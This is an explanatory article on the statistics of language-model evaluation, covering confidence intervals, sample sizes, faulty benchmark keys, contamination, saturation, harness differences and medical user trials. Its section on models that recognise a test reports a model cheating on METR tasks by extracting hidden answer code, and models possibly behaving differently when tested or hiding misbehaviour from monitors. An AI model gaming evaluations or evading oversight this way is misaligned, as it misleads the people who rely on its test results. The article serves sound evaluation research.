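| 1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 |

Most of the gain in precision comes from the first few runs. Treating ten runs as 1,980 separate questions would give a standard error of 1.1 points, about half the true one. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns of a similar mistake in tests of agents that operate a computer. A bootstrap that redraws only the runs greatly understates the uncertainty, so the paper redraws the scenarios first and then the runs within each one.

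Repeated runs help little if the model is consistent. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran several models ten times on each of the 165 agent tasks in the GAIA benchmark. On most tasks, the models either always passed or always failed. Models can be more consistent on one benchmark than on another with the same average score. The models in the NIST study averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. But they were less consistent across repeats of the same logic question, so extra runs would be more useful there.

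Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Suppose that on a true-or-false test, the model's chances of success on the questions are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, it always gives the answer it was previously more likely to give, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. The variance of a single run is 1/4 at either temperature, but at zero all of it comes from differences between questions, so repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% in another of Miller's examples.

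For accuracy on the benchmark itself, repeated runs have no such limit, because the questions are fixed and only prediction noise remains. With enough runs, the company could establish that B does better on these 198 questions, but those runs would not show that B would do better on other questions.

### How many questions are enough

An evaluator can calculate in advance whether a test is long enough to detect a given difference. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

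$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, v}{\delta^2}, \qquad v = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}.$$

The difference to detect is $\delta$. The two $z$ values set the risks of error, with 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, so the square of their sum is about 7.85. The variance $v$ is the sum of $\omega^2$, which is how much the gap between the models varies from question to question, and each model's prediction noise divided by its number of runs.

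For A and B, $v$ is about 0.09, because their results differ on 18 of 198 questions. Detecting a true lead of 3.0 points would take $7.85 \times 0.09 / 0.0303^2$, or about 770 questions, which is more than the 448 in all of GPQA. Detecting a lead of one point would take about 7,100. With 198 questions, the smallest lead that the company has an 80% chance of detecting is 6.0 points, or 12 questions. If B's true lead were 3.0 points, the test would give a significant result only about 30% of the time.

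If half of $v$ came from prediction noise, unlimited runs would lower the smallest detectable lead only from 6.0 to 4.2 points, so the company would still need more questions.

In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, and so advises that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly sets $\omega^2$ at 1/9. The stated assumptions (a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 questions. The advice is still sensible, since many comparisons between leading models involve differences of less than 3 points.

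### Why the usual formula fails on small tests

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that Miller's methods suit tests with thousands of questions but make the error bars too small on short ones. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the result behind the bell curve.) Short tests are common because specialist questions are expensive to write. One contract-reading benchmark with 510 documents cost an estimated $2 million.

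For a score of 95% on 20 questions, the usual formula gives an interval of 85.4% to 104.6%, even though a score can't exceed 100%. If the model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could still get other questions wrong.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval did much better. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy under which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors of what one would expect:

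$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 168 of 198 | 79.9% to 89.8% | 79.2% to 89.2% |

The Bayesian version starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. Its limits are within half a percentage point of the Wilson limits in all three rows. For A's result, the choice of method hardly matters. Since the Wilson interval also works on long tests and standard software includes it, an evaluator can use it every time without having to decide whether a test has enough questions for the usual formula.

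Short tests can also make comparisons between models misleading. Suppose one model gets four questions right that the other gets wrong on a 30-question test, and their results are otherwise the same. The usual paired formula gives a lead of 1.2 to 25.5 points, which is statistically significant. But if the models were equally good, all four differences would favour the same model one time in eight, just as four coin tosses would all land the same way.

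*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to find better methods for tests of 15 to 100 items. For right-or-wrong marks, it recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary question to each model's count of questions that only it got right, and two to the total, before applying the paired formula. In the 30-question example, the interval is −1.9 to 26.9 points, so the lead is no longer significant. The matching test is the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which refines the coin-toss calculation by giving half weight to the chance of the exact observed split. For A and B, it gives 17% instead of 24%.

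Bowyer et al. and Arawjo both advise against ordinary bootstrap intervals on small tests because they are too narrow. For paired comparisons, Bowyer et al. recommend their own Bayesian method, but in Arawjo's simulations the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case results and ran much faster. It can also be calculated by hand, so it seems the better default. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

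### No failures in 50 trials

Safety tests often produce no failures, and the usual formula for the standard error is least reliable for that result. If a model refuses all 50 requests for dangerous instructions, the observed failure rate is 0% and the formula gives a standard error of 0, so the confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%.

A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate $f$ could be without making this result surprising. If the trials are independent, the chance of 50 refusals in a row is $(1-f)^{50}$. For a model that fails 2% of the time, this is 36%, so a clean record would be quite ordinary. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

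$$(1-f)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%.$$

If there are no failures in 50 trials, the evaluator can report that result and add that the failure rate could be as high as about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick way to estimate this limit, and also gives 6%. A two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper limit, about 7%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at that end.

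This calculation shows how many trials a safety claim needs. If a company requires a failure rate below 5%, 50 clean trials are not quite enough, but 59 are. A limit of 1% takes 299 clean trials, and a limit of 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a million such requests would produce about a thousand failures. The trials also have to be independent. Fifty rewordings of one request are related, so they support a much weaker claim than 50 different requests.

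### Hierarchical models

Many evaluations test several AI models on several subjects, with a few tasks in each subject and repeated attempts at each task. A hierarchical statistical model analyses all these results together. It assumes that an AI model's accuracy in one subject provides some information about its accuracy in others, and it estimates from the data how much.

Partial pooling combines a model's score in each subject with its average across the other subjects, which prevents subjects with few questions from producing extreme scores by luck. The average gets more weight when accuracy varies less between subjects. Suppose a model gets all four astronomy questions right but averages 80% elsewhere. If the average has the weight of ten questions, the combined estimate for astronomy is $(4 + 8)/(4 + 10)$, or 86%. With 400 right answers out of 400, it would be 99.5%, because the astronomy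 results would outweigh the average.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, provides a free software package for such models called HiBayES. Users specify a prior, which describes the values they consider plausible before seeing the data, and the software returns 95% credible intervals. If the prior and the model are right, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. People often mistakenly interpret confidence intervals this way.

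In one example, Luettgau and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items right. A plain average over all the items would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two subjects' scores, with an interval that spanned both. Such a wide interval is reasonable if "overall" includes subjects nobody tested. The 47% is the relevant figure for someone who wants a coding assistant.

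Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky with little data. A model that gets 8 out of 10 questions right has a Wilson interval of 49% to 94%, which contains A's whole interval, but ten questions are too few to establish that the two models are equally good.

Keller and colleagues used a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 models. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simple formula, but it required more assumptions. It also estimated the difficulty of each question. On GPQA Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the models' results.

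The evidence that the extra work is worthwhile is strongest for agents. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on question-answering and agent benchmarks. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort moved a quarter as much as the cluster bootstrap's. The study uses and promotes HiBayES, so an independent comparison would be useful.

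### Uncertainty in leaderboard ranks

Ranks on a leaderboard are often less certain than the scores behind them, because a small change in score can move a model several places. If ten equally good models each had a true accuracy of 85%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their marks, the gap between first and last place on a test of 198 questions would average about 5.5 points by chance alone.

A simple way to express this uncertainty is to give each model a range of ranks. Its best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If B tops a list of ten models but is significantly better than only six of the others, its rank is between 1 and 4. Arawjo's software, evalstats, groups statistically tied models into rank bands.

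Models with tied scores can be awkward to group. Suppose three models score 85%, 88% and 91%, and any difference of more than 4.2 points is significant. The middle model ties with both of the others, but the top model is significantly better than the bottom one. Putting all three in a single band would hide that difference.

Making more comparisons also increases the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would find two or three such differences on average. Arawjo gives the example of choosing among eight models and five prompts, which involves 780 comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, prevents most false alarms. But it is too strict when all the models answer the same questions, so Arawjo recommends methods that account for the shared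 questions, such as the Romano–Wolf procedure for tests with at least 30 items. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no separate correction because it estimates everything at once.

### When each method is worth the effort

Most of these calculations take almost no compute compared with running the models. The main obstacle is often that the evaluator hasn't published the result for each question.

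| Method | What it requires | When it is worth using |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson interval | The number of questions and right answers | For any score based on right-or-wrong marks |
| Paired comparison | Both models' marks on every question | Before saying that one model is better |
| Adjustment for groups | A record of which questions share a source | When questions share a passage, template or software project |
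| Repeated runs | The full cost of the test each time | When answers vary between runs, especially if only these questions matter |
| Sample-size calculation | An estimate of how often the models will differ | Before paying to write or run a test |
| Hierarchical model | Statistical skill, a choice of prior and checks that the software found a stable answer | When results come from several small or uneven groups |

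Collecting planning data can take more model responses than the evaluation itself. Qiu's trial run on GSM-Symbolic to estimate $\rho$ took 2,560 responses, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation it was meant to plan. A trial run is worthwhile for a developer who will test dozens of versions on the same benchmark, but not for a single test. It may also be unnecessary if results from earlier systems are public. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of three earlier systems predicted the effect of drawing tasks from only two projects about as well as the results of ten systems did.

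## Errors that a confidence interval leaves out

Model A's confidence interval, roughly 80% to 90%, allows for luck in the choice of questions. It assumes that the answer key is right, that the model hadn't already seen the questions, and that the company reported a typical run. If any of these assumptions is false, a longer test of the same kind will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A reader can check for six such problems.

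| Problem | Usual effect on the score | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions or keys | Lowers it, though tests that are too lenient raise it | The best models agree on an answer that the key rejects |
| Contamination | Raises it | The model does worse on new or altered questions |
| Saturation | Shrinks the gaps between models | The top scores are nearly equal and have stopped rising |
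| Different test set-ups | Either way | Footnotes list different software, tools or effort |
| Selective reporting | Raises it | The number of runs is missing, or a usual benchmark is |
| Test recognition | Makes a model look safer, or less capable | The model's written reasoning mentions a test |

### Faulty questions and answer keys

Suppose the answer key for the 198-question test is wrong on 5% of the questions, or about ten. A model that answers every question correctly would be marked wrong on those ten and score 188 out of 198, or 94.9%.

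To score above 188, a model has to give wrong answers that match wrong keys. It could do this by luck, by sharing the question writer's misconception, or by having memorised the key. A score of 190 requires only two matches, so it is weak evidence for any of these explanations. A score of 198 requires all ten, which random guessing among four options would achieve about once in a million attempts. Unless the 5% estimate of wrong keys is badly off, a perfect score should make a reader suspect that the model had seen the answers.

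Wrong keys also affect models that score well below this limit. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options, its expected score is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)\frac{e}{3}.$$

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly scores 85.7%. Stronger models lose more, so a true gap of 3.0 points shrinks to 2.8. On a short test, individual keys can matter more than this average effect. Each time a correction changes the key from B's answer to A's, B loses a mark and A gains one, so three such corrections would erase B's six-mark lead.

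The quickest check is to read the questions that the strongest models get wrong, starting with those on which they all give the same answer. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to search more broadly for questions that appear online, options that give the answer away, and breaches of 19 rules educators use to write exams. They checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Every HellaSwag question they checked broke at least two of the rules.

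Ten models averaged 75% across the benchmarks on questions that broke two or more rules and 84% on the rest. When the researchers removed the badly written questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the ranking less. The tool is better for choosing which questions to read than for deciding which ones are faulty. On the writing rules, its best single judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time, compared with 74% for a program that never reported a fault.

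Repairing a benchmark can introduce new errors. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the answer key lists "zero". A language model added the distractor "does not change", which is also correct. The tool flagged correct distractors in 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions, so part of MMLU-Pro's extra difficulty may come from questions with two right answers.

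### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In a coding benchmark, the tests that check the program serve as the answer key. SWE-bench takes its tasks from past fixes to open-source software. The model reads a description of the problem and has to change the code to pass tests that the model can't see. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and released 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies later quoted SWE-bench Verified scores in product launches.

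In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limits or flaws in the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

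The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task didn't mention. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that OpenAI picked because o3 struggled with them, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could fairly pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would have little room left to improve.

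GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Anthropic has reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, about ten points above the rough limit. Memorisation could explain part of that excess, but some of the 82 tasks were extremely hard rather than impossible, and a strong model may guess what the tests require.

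OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, flagged 200 tasks as broken, while human engineers flagged 249. In one task, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

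Some broken tests are too lenient and pass unfinished work, so subtracting 30% from 100% would not give the highest fair score. The engineers chose leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. With those left out, about 75% of the tasks could be passed fairly, yet the best model scored 80.3%. The model may have gained some of the difference by correctly guessing unstated requirements. But according to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index because some models copied the solution from the project's history.

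Faulty tasks don't always change which model comes first. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. The faulty version was therefore adequate for choosing between agents with very different scores, but not for estimating how often an agent would succeed.

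### Contamination

One way to look for contamination is to ask a model to recite the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, varying its approach over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. A model that can't recite a task may still do better on it for having seen it in training, because it may have learned the method without memorizing the text.

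Another check is to search for the questions online. BenchMarker did this and found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions it sampled. In validation, 86% of the questions it flagged were online, but the reported figures imply that it missed more than 40% of the questions that people had found online. Balepur and colleagues conclude that contaminated questions tend to inflate accuracy, though their results are mixed. Models scored 85% on the MMLU questions that the tool found online and 75% on the others, but in eight of the 12 benchmarks they did slightly worse on the online questions. Questions that are online may also be easier or harder to begin with.

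Questions written after a model's training ended avoid contamination. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming problems along with their release dates. The new questions may be harder than the old ones, so the evaluator also needs a comparison model that was trained before either set existed. Suppose the tested model scores 90% on old questions and 80% on new ones, while the comparison model falls from 70% to 62%. Greater difficulty probably explains about eight points of the tested model's fall, which leaves about two for contamination. With 100 questions in each set, a two-point difference could easily be chance.

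Evaluators can also change the names, numbers or wording of old questions, provided that the new versions are equally difficult. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a different approach for tasks that are hard to alter. A second Claude model compares each SWE-bench solution with the original fix and estimates the probability that the first model memorised it, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then recalculates the score without the solutions suspected of being memorised. According to *Section 6*, a companion summary, the model's gains remained no matter how strict the filter was.

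This is good evidence that copying doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the filter detects similar text, so it can miss a model that has memorized what a hidden test requires and writes different code to meet it, as GPT-5.2 may have done with `edit_only`. Altered questions have a similar limitation, because training a model on thousands of problems of the same type can raise its score on both the old and the altered versions, even if the developer never used the test itself.

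### Saturation

A statistical tie between the top models doesn't always mean that a benchmark is saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the tied scores are also close to the highest that seems achievable. If the top models are tied at a low score, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model might still score clearly higher than the rest.

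They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}.$$

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the chance error. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the study calculated the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, it replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 198 questions counts as if it had 14. If the top five models on that test scored between 90% and 94%, the index would be 0.86, which the study classes as high. With all 198 questions in the formula, it would be 0.11, which is low. When the study used the full number, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same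 class, though their order from most to least saturated barely changed. It is therefore safer to use the study to compare benchmarks than to say that half of them are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with the number of questions is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. The link with age was weak in the simple comparison and wasn't statistically significant. Of the benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions. Open-ended benchmarks were no less saturated than closed ones, so removing the answer options from a saturated test may only help for a while.

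Adding questions can separate the leading models again if they still differ on sound questions, but not if the only questions they still get wrong are faulty. Saturation can also be a good sign, because the models may have mastered the task.

Models with nearly equal scores aren't interchangeable. Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that leading models with similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. When they repeated published studies in education and political science, switching the model that labelled the data changed some estimated effects by more than 80%.

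### One model under two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, and OpenAI then reported 38.3% for the same model.

The two figures come from different games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a fairer comparison on the public games, where the model scored 13.3% with ARC Prize's software and 38.3% with OpenAI's. ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the game's record when the record grew too long. OpenAI's software kept the reasoning and summarised old material.

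ARC Prize defended its approach by arguing that one standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. When ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, it published results for both approaches in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | With OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
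| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning changed scores by up to 45 points with the standard software but hardly mattered with OpenAI's settings. The standard scores are better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, while the scores with OpenAI's settings show what a customer who uses its features could expect on this kind of game.

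A low score can also reflect slow software. When Buchanan and colleagues kept the OpenAI model the same but changed the agent software, accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, which suggests that the agent had run out of time.

The amount of memory available to an agent can affect its score. When Anthropic gave agents up to three times the recommended amount, fewer runs crashed, but the score barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, the test became easier because agents could install large packages and solve tasks by methods that had been impossible before. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points on agent benchmarks unless the set-ups match.

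The service that runs the model can cause errors too. Epoch AI found that some services cut answers short, and that one didn't receive the requested reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at every level. Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks they can't get to run. OpenAI once tested two models on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A score of 70% on those 477 would be 66.8% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

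The number of attempts also needs checking. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task will score about 50% if the evaluator averages its attempts, but about 94% if one success in four independent attempts is enough. Scores on the same benchmark may also come from different versions of the test, because its owners may revise it. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, changed the time and memory limits, repaired some tasks and removed those that models had saturated.

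### Selective reporting

A company can mislead people with accurate scores by reporting only the best ones. If model A's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs would be about three points above its average, which is as large as B's lead. The same thing happens if a company privately tests ten versions of a model before entering a leaderboard and publishes only the best. The published score will be partly luck, and a confidence interval calculated from it alone won't account for the nine unpublished versions.

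Choosing which benchmarks to report has a similar effect. If two models are equally good, each would lead on about five of ten benchmarks, and either company could publish only the five on which its model leads. Companies also report results on tests that nobody else can inspect. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI compared it only with its own earlier model and didn't describe the tasks. A company can also have a good reason to leave out a benchmark. Anthropic omitted MMMU-Pro from its results for Claude Mythos Preview because it couldn't resolve its concerns about contamination.

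Other people can make a selective comparison by accident. After GPT-6 Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second figure came from the standard software. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it made this mistake too. With the standard software, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

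TNW also reports, citing *Fortune*, that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch announcement after publication. Astra's stated hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some of the changes favoured competitors, and an evaluation specialist told *Fortune* that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. A company could answer most suspicions by publishing how many runs and versions it tested and explaining any later correction.

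Companies' own figures seem fairly trustworthy on simple tests. Epoch AI found no significant difference between the developer's GPQA score and its own for any of the top models it checked. Its standard errors were two to three points, so the check would usually have missed an exaggeration of less than about four points, and the gap between A and B is smaller than that.

### Models that recognise a test

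A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. If it acts more cautiously during tests, a safety benchmark will make it look safer than it is in use, and if it holds back on a test of dangerous abilities, it will look less capable than it is. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, or compare its behaviour in artificial and realistic versions of the same task.

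METR (2026), an independent evaluator, saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. It also detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. The result depended on how the evaluators counted the cheating:

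| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first interval contains neither of the other two estimates, because it allows for chance but not for a different marking rule. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

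METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous behaviour. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't tell from an ordinary pre-release test whether such a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication, but METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

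## Whether a score predicts performance in use

Even if further testing confirms that model B is better than model A at graduate-level science questions, a laboratory still doesn't know how well B will help it plan experiments. On the benchmark, B gets a complete question and gives one answer, but few people use a chatbot that way.

A chemist using a model may leave out an important detail from a question or ignore a good answer. Jobs also tend to be longer and less clearly defined than test items. If a job has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 61% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because models can correct their own mistakes, or lower, if the model misinterprets the request at the start.

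Most benchmarks also count every mistake equally. Imagine that 1,000 people ask a triage service whether they need emergency care, and 50 of them do. The table compares three invented tools.

| | Tool P | Tool Q | Tool R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Missed emergencies | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Needless trips to hospital | 80 | 95 | 148 |
| Total harm, if a missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless trips | 1,080 | 345 | 248 |

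P and Q are equally accurate, but P's mistakes do three times as much harm as Q's. R is the least accurate and does the least harm.

Much work also has to satisfy a particular person, such as a client or an editor, who may never have written down what they want. Evaluators seldom assess this. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance and only 30% included anything centred on people.

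### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much depends on the person asking. *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

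The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and every group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later used a language model to simulate the patient.

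| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people given models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). None of the three model groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing a course of action. Without a control group, the researchers might have concluded that the models helped, because participants did much better than the 20% expected from guessing.

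The conversations went wrong in two places. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often doing worse than when they were given the whole scenario. Many participants then left the relevant condition out of their final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of its suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

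In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Scores on exam questions would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the same model in the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

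The simulated patients were also a poor guide, because they did better than real people and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success. Results from simulated users can also depend on which model simulates them. Caban describes an experiment with customer-service agents in which the success rate varied by up to nine percentage points with the model that played the customer. In the same experiment, speakers of African American Vernacular English had less success than speakers of Standard American English, a difference that a single average would hide.

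The participants used the models between August and October 2024, so the 34.5% is not a measurement of today's chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a scenario. People who are really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully, or they might panic.

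Doctors, too, can do worse with an AI's help than the AI does alone. Bean and colleagues cite two studies that found this. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only slightly.

### Diagnosis one step at a time

Microsoft tried to make the test more like a doctor's work. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who runs the company's health unit, said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe a benchmark that starts with a short case summary. The model or doctor then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis.

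A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. If the file doesn't contain the result of a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one. In an early trial it replied "Not Available" instead, which hinted that the test was the wrong one to order (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, preliminary report, 2025). Another model compares the final diagnosis with the correct one and scores it from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as right.

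The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors with different roles, such as challenging the leading theory or avoiding unnecessary tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
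| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

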